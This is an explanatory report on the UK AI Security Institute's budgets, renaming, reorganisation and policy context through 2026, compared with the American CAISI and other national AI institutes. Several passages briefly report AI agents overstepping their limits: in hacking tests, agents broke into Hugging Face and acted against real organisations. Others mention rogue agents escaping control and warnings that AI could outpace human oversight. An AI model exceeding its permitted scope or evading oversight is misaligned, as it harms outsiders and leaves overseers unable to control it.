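Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 and inherited an institute that Rishi Sunak had launched and promised to fund until 2030. The new ministers could easily have dropped AISI as Sunak's personal project, and within about a month they had cancelled £1.3 billion of Conservative plans for AI and computing. But they kept AISI, renamed it in February 2025, and in June 2025 gave it £240 million over four years, a slightly smaller annual budget than before.

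### What Labour wanted AISI for

Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, which Sunak's ministers had declined to do. Soon after the election, the government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, a minister said the law would build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at the Seoul summit and would strengthen AISI's role. In January 2025, ministers added in an answer published by UK Parliament (2025) that the law would put the institute "on a permanent footing".

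Labour planned to regulate frontier models, so it needed people who understood them. AISI already employed more than 30 technical researchers. If Labour had closed the institute, it would have had to recruit a similar team.

AISI also had money for the year. Eight days after the election, DSIT's permanent secretary approved a memorandum explaining the department's 2024–25 budget (DSIT, 2024). The memorandum shows that several other departments were contributing to AISI's costs, as they had to the Taskforce's, and that their contributions rose by £6.5 million from the year before. Officials had prepared the figures during the campaign, so the increase is weak evidence of Labour's views.

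### The computing cuts of August 2024

The £1.3 billion that Labour cancelled included £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million of extra funding for the AI Research Resource, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. DSIT called both "unfunded", because the previous government had announced them without putting the money in its spending plans. Labour kept a further £300 million that was already in place for the AI Research Resource.

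The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported that Edinburgh had by then spent £31 million on a building for the machine. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Even if they were right, one year's underspend would not have paid for a project of this size. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

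AISI passed Kyle's test for 2024–25 because its money for that year was in the budget. The test would have been harder to pass for later years, because Sunak's pledge to fund AISI until 2030 also came from a government that had not yet set budgets for those years. AISI therefore needed a new decision from Labour.

Closing AISI would also have saved little. The £1.3 billion would have funded it for almost 20 years at £66 million a year.

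The cuts still affected AISI indirectly, since it shares the AI Research Resource with other researchers. Labour later reversed much of the decision. In the June 2025 Spending Review, it promised a twentyfold expansion of the resource and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, Highways Magazine reported. In July it promised AISI dedicated access to public computing, according to *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), an overview by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

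### The Action Plan and the law that did not arrive

The Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on the Taskforce, wrote it. Most of its 50 recommendations were about computing, skills and getting businesses and public services to use AI. One was to continue to support and grow AISI, including its research on evaluations and on society's resilience to AI. The government agreed to take forward all 50.

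A Treasury minister used similar language in the *FST letter on AI governance*, written to a peer after a Lords debate on 14 January. The minister said the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute. The Treasury controls departments' budgets, so this was a useful written promise for AISI five months before the Spending Review.

The promised law made less progress. In March 2025, an MP asked about giving AISI powers to oversee frontier models and enforce safety testing. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, replied that the government still had an "ambition" to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament. By July, in a written answer headed "AI Security Institute", she was instead stressing that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. Sunak's government had taken much the same view.

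At the end of 2025, no law established AISI. It was a directorate of DSIT with no separate legal existence, so a later government could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks he wanted AISI to focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

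Ministers also said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that DSIT was dealing with those subjects elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely.

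Kyle called all this a change of emphasis and said AISI's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement titled "AI Security Institute", he told MPs that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

That was true of the best-known tests, but AISI's original remit had also covered discrimination. DSIT had suggested in the founding paper that AISI might develop ways to check training data for bias.

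The announcement gave no new budget and did not mention any team leaving. Seven weeks later, in its research allocations for 2025–26, DSIT (2025) described AISI's £66 million as "continued investment". The institute kept its chair and stayed in the same department. Ministers announced only one change to its organisation, the criminal misuse team, and did not say how many people would join it.

### Whether safety lost out

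Critics thought that ministers had downgraded safety, and some suspected them of following Donald Trump's new administration, which was hostile to talk of AI risk. The timing did not help the government, since Kyle spoke only days after an international AI summit in Paris and his department announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. Anthropic would explore how its Claude models could improve public services, while AISI continued to test those models for dangers. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

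The new name was also confusing. The founding paper had defined AI safety as preventing all harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic harm. It had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack and theft. By those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would protect AI systems but not address most of the harm they might do to people. Kyle, however, used "security" to mean protecting the country from serious harm that AI could cause or make easier.

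Kyle answered the critics by saying that the gravest risks stayed in scope. He told Onwurah that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and cited the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. The danger from the models themselves is that people lose control of AI, which many of those most worried about safety consider the worst risk. He also told AISI to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

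AISI's later work supports him on this point. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming, and it also kept some research on society. After Adam Beaumont became interim director in autumn 2025, AISI's website listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, alongside how AI could influence people's views.

The critics have a better case on bias. Only AISI could test unreleased models, and Kyle's letter did not suggest that either DSIT programme would do so. AISI would no longer check before release whether, for example, a frontier model treats job applicants unfairly because of their race, and it is unclear who in government would.

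### The £240 million settlement

Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, presented the Spending Review on 11 June 2025. Civil Service World reported that AISI's £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. AISI's share was 12%. A new Sovereign AI Unit, which would support British AI companies, was to get up to £500 million.

Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) explains that the Treasury set most day-to-day budgets for three years, to 2028–29, but capital budgets for four, to 2029–30. AISI's £240 million covers four years, probably because DSIT counts research and development as capital spending. It would be easy to divide the total by three by mistake, which would give £80 million a year and wrongly suggest that AISI's budget was rising by 21%.

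DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* confirmed in October that the £240 million was for the period ending in 2029–30. The table below gives the yearly figures from the plans DSIT (2025) released the same day, and their value in 2025–26 prices assuming, for illustration, inflation of 2.5% a year.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025–26 prices |
|---|---|---|
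| 2025–26 | £66m | £66.0m |
| 2026–27 | £60m | £58.5m |
| 2027–28 | £60m | £57.1m |
| 2028–29 | £60m | £55.7m |
| 2029–30 | £60m | £54.4m |
| **Total, 2026–27 to 2029–30** | **£240m** | **£225.7m** |

By the last year, AISI would have 18% less to spend than in 2025–26, after inflation. The difference is almost £12 million a year, enough to employ 58 people at a full cost of £200,000 each. That was the plan until ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026.

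DSIT gave no reason for the drop from £66 million to £60 million. AISI launched two grant schemes in 2025, so grants may account for some of the extra £6 million that year.

Most of DSIT's other research programmes did better. Between 2025–26 and 2029–30, planned funding rises by 13% for UKRI and more than doubles for ARIA, from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine programmes in DSIT's plans, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European research have less funding in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The European contribution falls partly because an older funding guarantee is winding down.

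AISI's budget therefore held roughly steady in cash terms and was due to shrink after inflation. The Action Plan had promised to "grow" AISI, and its staff did grow, to more than 100 in technical roles by March 2026, but its planned funding did not.

### How the totals fit together

The £66 million for 2025–26 and the £240 million add up to £306 million for the five years to March 2030, an average of £61 million a year.

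The Star's figure of £360 million is £54 million higher. The difference could be what AISI and the Taskforce received before April 2025. Adding the full £100 million from 2023 would give £406 million, which is probably too high because the Taskforce had two missions that AISI did not take over.

The settlement is harder to compare with the 2023 pledge, because the 2024–25 figure behind the pledge is unknown. If that figure was £50 million, half of the original £100 million, then £60 million is 20% more in cash. With inflation at 2.5% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would still be worth 6% more than £50 million in 2024–25.

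The result depends heavily on that starting figure. If AISI had more than £53 million in 2024–25, £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth less than that earlier budget was. If it had more than £60 million, Labour has fallen short of Sunak's pledge even in cash. Sunak did not promise to raise the budget with inflation, so the cash comparison is the fairer test of whether Labour kept his promise. The inflation-adjusted comparison is more useful for judging how much work AISI can do.

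### What AISI actually spent

These are all planned budgets. As in 2023–24, DSIT did not list AISI separately in the spending breakdown in its 2025–26 accounts. The breakdown includes bodies that spent as little as £10 million, but those are separate organisations with their own accounts, while AISI was part of the department.

Spending can differ substantially from plans. Unlike AISI, ARIA has its own line, and it spent £152 million in 2025–26 against a planned £184 million, 17% less. AISI could have missed its budget by a similar margin without anyone outside government noticing. A government that wants to copy AISI's budget should ask the UK government how much AISI actually spent.

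### What protected the money

AISI cost little compared with the rest of DSIT's spending. The £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years. The NAO found that in 2024–25 DSIT spent £735.5 million less than Parliament had approved, which is 11 times AISI's annual budget. A minister looking for savings would have gained little by closing AISI and would have had to explain why Britain was giving up a body that other countries were copying.

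DSIT's research budget was also growing, so ministers did not have to cut something else to keep AISI. In autumn 2024 Kyle told a committee that the department's research funding had risen by 8.5% after inflation, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

Both main parties had reasons to support AISI. The Conservatives had created it and could hardly attack Labour for keeping it. Labour needed its expertise for the promised law, at least at first. Clifford's move from advising Sunak to writing Labour's plan also made it easier for the new government to adopt the institute. But neither party put AISI into law.

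The focus on national security probably helped as well. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) listed security as the country's first priority, ahead of health and then the economy, four months after AISI had put "security" in its name. However, there is no public record of the Treasury's reasons for the £240 million. Being a security body may have protected AISI from cuts, but it did not bring an increase, while the same review raised the intelligence agencies' budget by £600 million after inflation.

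AISI also gained from having its budget planned several years ahead. In 2024–25 it had relied partly on transfers from other departments. From April 2025 it had its own line in DSIT's published research budget, where outsiders could see any cut. From October it had planned figures to 2030, so it could offer a researcher a two-year post without waiting for the next annual budget. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), welcomed the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it made planning easier. DSIT kept the right to move money away from programmes it judged to be underperforming, so AISI still had to show each year that it was worth the cost.

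## Security incidents, reorganisation and £120 million more, 2026

AISI began 2026 as a directorate of DSIT, with a budget due to fall to £60 million a year in April. By December DSIT no longer existed, AISI was part of the office that supports the prime minister, and the Treasury had promised it another £120 million. During the year, AI models had become much better at hacking, and some had attacked real organisations during tests.

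### Mythos in Parliament

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos in April gave British ministers their own evidence about a model that the public could not use. The Star reported that security experts cited the findings widely. By May, the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach.

The tests had less effect on British policy at first. MPs questioned DSIT ministers that month, and Westminster Brief reproduced the exchanges. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, and gave Mythos as an example.

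Several MPs wanted more than access, and one asked when ministers would move from voluntary commitments to enforceable standards. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. AISI can only advise developers, so this reflects a limit of its role more than a flaw in its tests. Narayan replied that some of the images were already illegal and that existing rules covered AI where people used it, but he did not offer a new law or more money.

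### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking ability. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the extra British money to the pressure these events put on governments. Also in July, agents in one of AISI's own hacking evaluations acted against real people and organisations.

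The Mythos tests had shown what a model could do to a simulated company. In the summer's incidents, models harmed real outsiders while their developers were supposed to be in control of them. In September, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, that the incidents and new warnings from researchers had brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

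The alarm better explains the October money than AISI's move to the centre of government. The new prime minister ordered that move in July, before METR published its findings and before the debate Martin described peaked.

### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He wanted a "stronger, more strategic centre" of government, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). He abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments.

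Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, regional power and social care. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government and that experts disagreed about the result.

When the Lords asked an urgent question about the plans, the minister Ruth Anderson said that UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit would go to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Government Digital Service would go to the culture department, and AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

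Two days after the fact sheet, Burnham launched an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser (Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, soon took charge of its staff. Narayan, the AI minister, began attending Cabinet.

Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, feared that AISI would lose momentum because of the change. He expected any new department to take 12 months to settle down, which he said was equivalent to three generations of frontier models. Anderson answered by stressing Narayan's new role.

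The reorganisation does not seem to have set AISI back a year. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At the end of November, four months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the footer of AISI's website still placed it in that department.

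### Who answers for AISI's spending

Until July, DSIT's permanent secretary answered to Parliament for AISI's money. A statement issued eight days before the reorganisation (DSIT, 2026) listed the public bodies with their own accounting officers, such as UKRI and ARIA. AISI was not on the list. It was part of the core department, where the permanent secretary delegated authority to directors general, who delegated it to directors.

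If the same rule applies after AISI's move, the accounting officer for the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is now responsible for its spending. The Lords exchange did not cover this. Anderson confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion research budget would continue, but Computer Weekly reported no similar promise about AISI's £60 million.

The move could make AISI's budget harder to follow, because the new office does not appear to have published a budget line for AISI, as DSIT did in its research plans. But AISI no longer competes with UKRI and ARIA for a share of DSIT's research budget.

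MPs have examined the reorganisation as a whole. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter from three ministers and hearings on 15 September. The six witnesses came from research, business and policy organisations, and none came from AISI.

### Hiring and independence after the move

The Civil Service Commission had agreed with DSIT to exempt AISI from open competition. The new office could probably obtain the same exemption, but it would have to account for the appointments itself.

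AISI's terms for recruits changed little, and it was still advertising the same maximum pay in September. A post close to the prime minister may attract some researchers who want to influence policy.

The reorganisation has had a mixed effect on AISI's independence. In DSIT, AISI worked for the same ministers as the Sovereign AI Unit, whose job is to help British AI companies grow. The two are now in separate departments, so the minister who promotes the industry has less influence over the people who test its products.

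But AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister, the politician with the most to gain or lose from its findings. It is not a separate legal entity and has no independent board to protect its decisions about what to publish. A prime minister could now more easily delay the release of an awkward test result or bring forward a useful one. There is no public evidence that Burnham has tried to do either.

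Narayan (2026) offered factory inspection as a historical model for the institute in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech at Imperial College London. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in textile mills, but that these achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison supports funding AISI, but AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

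### The £120 million and its timing

HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October, four days before the new chancellor John Healey's first Budget. AISI was to spend it on testing new systems, on research, and on technical standards for reducing the risks.

The money almost certainly adds to the £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review. The Treasury called it "additional", and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) called it "extra". A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, referred to "another £500 million" from the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £200 million cannot be AISI's whole settlement, which was larger.

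The £120 million is probably new money, since it is repeatedly described as "additional" and "extra". But AISI was already due to receive exactly £120 million over two years, so ministers could have been announcing the existing budget again.

None of these announcements gave the years the money covers. The government promised in the executive summary of HM Treasury's Budget document that every measure was fully funded over the forecast, which runs to 2031–32, but that does not show when AISI will receive its money. The table gives AISI's annual budget under each reading, assuming that the planned £60 million a year continues.

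| Reading | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £240m |
| All in 2027–28 | £60m | £180m | £60m | £60m | £360m |
| Two years from 2027–28 | £60m | £120m | £120m | £60m | £360m |
| Three years from 2027–28 | £60m | £100m | £100m | £100m | £360m |
| Four years from 2026–27 | £90m | £90m | £90m | £90m | £360m |

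Another item in the package may indicate how long the £120 million is meant to last. The Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, while Reuters listed £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the money lasts a little over two years, perhaps from early 2027 to March 2029, when the Spending Review's day-to-day budgets end. If the £120 million is spread over the same period, AISI would get about £52 million extra in a full year, for a budget of roughly £112 million.

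However, AISI's existing settlement runs to March 2030, which would favour the three-year reading and a budget of £100 million a year. The one-year reading is the least likely, because AISI would have to triple its spending in a year, when its technical team took about two years to triple in size.

The best estimate is therefore a budget of £100 million to £120 million a year from April 2027, 50% to 80% more than AISI had in 2025–26. If AISI spent half of an extra £40 million a year on technical staff, it could hire 100 of them at a full cost of £200,000 each and roughly double the team, though ministers set no such target. If the money covers only two years, the budget would fall back to £60 million in 2029–30 unless the next spending review replaced the money, and AISI would find it hard to offer long contracts.

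### What the £360 million counts

The £240 million settlement and the extra £120 million from the Budget add up to £360 million, the same total that The Star gave in May for AISI's government funding. This must be a coincidence, since the newspaper published its figure five months before the Treasury announced the extra money.

The newspaper did not explain what the £360 million included, but it is most likely a cumulative total that runs to 2030. AISI's planned budgets from 2025–26 onwards add up to £306 million. The remaining £54 million would be plausible funding for 2024–25, in which case the total would cover six financial years at an average of £60 million a year. The newspaper may instead have transposed the digits of £306 million.

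If the total is cumulative, the October money raises it to £480 million. Neither the old total nor the new one is an annual budget. The two are easy to confuse because the newspaper valued the old total at $480 million.

### What the rest of the package pays for

Reuters put the whole package at about £600 million before the Budget. On Budget day Koopman reported a total of more than £700 million, with further items for security. The main security programmes were:

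| Programme | Funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120m | Test models, do research and develop technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |
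| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitor rogue AI agents and respond to incidents |
| Cyber security for public services | £24m | Protect hospitals, schools and local authorities |

The other five programmes have £359 million between them, three times as much as AISI's increase. Ministers want AISI to find out what AI models can do and how to make them safer, and are paying other bodies to defend the country against the consequences.

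The difference is clearest in biology. AISI tests whether a chatbot would help somebody make a pathogen. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which gets £100 million of the £165 million, will use AI to detect and track biological threats, whether or not a chatbot was involved. The remaining £65 million is for stronger surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding. The credits give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two developers whose models AISI tests. AISI does not receive the credits, so the risk to its judgement is indirect.

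The cyber programmes divide the work in a similar way. AISI measures how well a model can attack a network, and the two new programmes, with £130 million between them, will look for weaknesses in real British systems and help to defend them. The Cyber Shield's budget includes a £25 million challenge fund for outside companies. The Cabinet Office reported that two earlier pilots had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems, which is some evidence that the approach works.

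The boundary is less clear for rogue agents. On 12 October the government said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it usually plans for. On 28 October Healey gave £40 million to a separate unit to monitor agents and respond to incidents. This should mean that AISI's researchers don't have to run the emergency response. But the new unit will need people who understand how agents behave and escape control, and AISI is one of the few places in government where it could find them.

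### The directors' letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. They reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

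The next day, Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the second, the directors warned that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them, though they added that they "remain highly uncertain".

That caution is some evidence that the move to the centre has not led AISI to exaggerate. The directors did not tell the prime minister that a loss of control was likely, or give him a date. But the letter also had a political use. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter arrived, and told MPs he had taken considerable advice before speaking. His office asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He probably had his plans ready and wanted AISI's authority behind them.

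### Burnham's response

Burnham told the committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for international agreement:

- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

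Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact". He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

He also had a domestic reason for urgency. A recent cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could reflect better detection or reporting, but it was still large enough to be concerning.

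Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked whether the companies would accept the principles. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham answered that the companies were worried and wanted guardrails. He suggested independent experts might work inside the labs, but did not say whether they would come from AISI.

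Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI and called the institute "a global asset". He also gave it three more tasks: publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, supporting companies with independent evaluations of their models, and making its expertise available to other countries. AISI had already published a first list of areas for technical standards in October.

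Neither the passages Burnham read out nor his office's announcement mentioned extra staff for AISI, and the announcement included no new money for the institute, only a reminder of the Budget. Yet writing standards and advising foreign governments take up the time of the same experienced researchers who design AISI's tests. In October Narayan put the technical team at "over a hundred", as DSIT had in March.

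## What other governments spend and employ

AISI had a planned budget of £60 million for 2026–27 and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, had about £7.5 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the institutes in Singapore, Canada and Australia have around £5 million a year each. Britain's budget is far larger than any of these four, though its lead over Singapore is much smaller relative to the size of their economies. Britain has weaker legal powers than the European Union.

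### The figures on one basis

The table converts each budget to pounds a year, at about $1.33 (The Star's rate) and A$1.92 to the pound. The Australian rate is implied by Weatherall's *Red warning light* (2026), which valued AISI's £240 million settlement at about A$460 million. The fourth column shows how much each country spends per £1 million of GDP, using approximate 2025 figures. Dashes mark missing figures, not zeros.

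| Evaluator | Launched | Budget a year | Per £1m of GDP | Staff | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | 2023 | £60m | £20 | Over 100 technical, about 200 in all | Tests and advises |
| US (CAISI) | 2023 | £7.5m | 33p | – | Tests and advises |
| Singapore | 2024 | £5.7m | £13 | – | Research and testing |
| Canada | 2024 | £5.2m | £3 | – | Research and advice |
| Australia | 2026 | £4.6m | £3 | – | Tests and advises |
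| EU AI Office | 2024 | – | – | Over 125 in all (2025) | Enforces the EU's AI Act |
| Japan | 2024 | – | – | – | Research and guidance |
| South Korea | 2024 | – | – | – | Research and testing |
| France | 2025 | – | – | – | Coordinates existing bodies |
| India | 2025 | – | – | – | Coordinates research institutions |
| China | 2025 | – | – | – | Coordinates existing bodies |

The American and Australian figures come from official budgets. The figures for Singapore (A$11 million a year) and Canada (A$50 million over five years) are less reliable because they are Weatherall's rounded conversions into Australian dollars. The Canadian figure may be in Canadian dollars, but the two currencies are close enough in value that this would make little difference.

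### Where the British lead is large and where it shrinks

AISI's budget is eight times CAISI's appropriation and 10 to 13 times the budgets of the three smaller institutes. If the money that ministers promised in October raises it to between £100 million and £120 million, AISI will have 13 to 16 times what CAISI had in 2026.

Britain spends about 0.002% of its GDP on AISI. Singapore spends about two-thirds of that share, so Britain's lead over Singapore shrinks from ten to one in cash to three to two as a share of GDP. Britain's lead over the United States grows from eight to one in cash to about 60 to one by the same measure.

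Spending as a share of national income is a good measure of a government's effort, but it doesn't reliably show what its evaluator can do. A thorough test of a frontier model needs about the same computing power and expertise in Singapore as in London, so Singapore's institute is limited by its £5.7 million budget, even though that sum may be generous for a small country.

Budgets also give a rough idea of staff numbers where no count is published. At a full cost of £200,000 a head, Australia's £4.6 million would pay for 23 people and CAISI's £7.5 million for 37, if the institutes bought nothing else. These are rough limits because salaries differ between countries, but neither institute could employ close to AISI's 100 technical staff on its own budget.

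The UK's lead does not extend to model access. American officials could also test Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and the leading American developers are under US jurisdiction whatever CAISI's budget.

AISI is well ahead in published tests and had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Australia has mainly contributed to joint exercises with other countries. Its AI Safety Institute lists exercises on methods for testing foundation models, how AI performs in different languages, and the risk that AI agents will leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

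Comparing budgets would mean little for several countries, even if the figures were available. The French, Indian and Chinese bodies are networks of existing organisations, which already pay most of the people involved. A small central budget could therefore support a fair amount of testing, and a large one might mostly pay for work already under way.

### CAISI's budget and its parent agency

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement science agency in the US Department of Commerce. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that it had received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

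There are other figures for the same year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million. That includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology, because the loan covers two years. NIST's budget office gives CAISI's starting point as $11 million.

Congress also set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI and how to measure it, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the text that Federal Budget IQ reproduces. Officials could have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed Congress's instructions.

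The choice of figure makes a big difference to the comparison:

- With the $10 million appropriation alone, AISI has eight times as much money.
- With the loan included, it has a little over five times as much.
- With all $55 million of NIST's AI money, which is about £41 million, it has only one and a half times as much.

The last ratio overstates the American effort, because most of NIST's AI research has little to do with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. But the first slightly understates it, because CAISI can draw on NIST's measurement scientists and its experience of writing standards, which a stand-alone institute would have to pay for itself. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) also lists a separate AI programme in its Information Technology Laboratory alongside CAISI.

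CAISI also has a different job from AISI. NIST gives it five areas of focus, and only two of them, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, are mainly about security. The other three are spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, and tracking competition with China. A dollar of CAISI's budget therefore probably pays for less safety testing than a dollar of AISI's.

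### Proposals to raise CAISI's budget

Officials, members of Congress and think tanks have proposed giving CAISI more money. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the White House's request for fiscal 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an enlarged "CAISI+", gives the highest estimate. Two other figures come from a House bill and from a draft law described in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

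| Proposal | Amount a year | In pounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m | £15m | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" CAISI | $26m | £20m | Think-tank estimate |
| White House request for 2027 | $28m | £21m | Before Congress in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100m | £75m | Draft that stalled before its introduction |
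| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | $67m–$155m | £50m–£116m | Think-tank memo |

The White House wants the extra money for testing commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models. But it also asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget to $854 million, a 28% cut when projects that Congress had added for particular places and institutions are excluded. CAISI relies on NIST for support, so cutting NIST's budget might offset some of the benefit of the extra $17 million.

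The Institute for Progress identified the tasks that the government had given CAISI and estimated the cost of the staff, computing and programmes for them. It estimated that a minimal centre, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million. The White House's request is close to that figure and would still leave CAISI with about a third of AISI's planned budget.

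The Federation of American Scientists proposed a much larger organisation with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost another $155 million to $275 million to set up. AISI uses public supercomputers that the government pays for separately, so the annual figure for CAISI+ and AISI's £60 million do not cover exactly the same costs. But the lower end of the annual range for CAISI+ is below AISI's present budget, and the upper end is close to what AISI may have from 2027.

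The $100 million figure comes from the draft Great American AI Act, written by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reported that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

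Obernolte then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. His AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved it unanimously. During the session Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

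The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the argument over money to endanger the bill. Obernolte pressed the case again in July, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The bill would authorise spending of up to $20 million on CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate annual laws. AISI has no equivalent law, but it has planned budgets up to March 2030.

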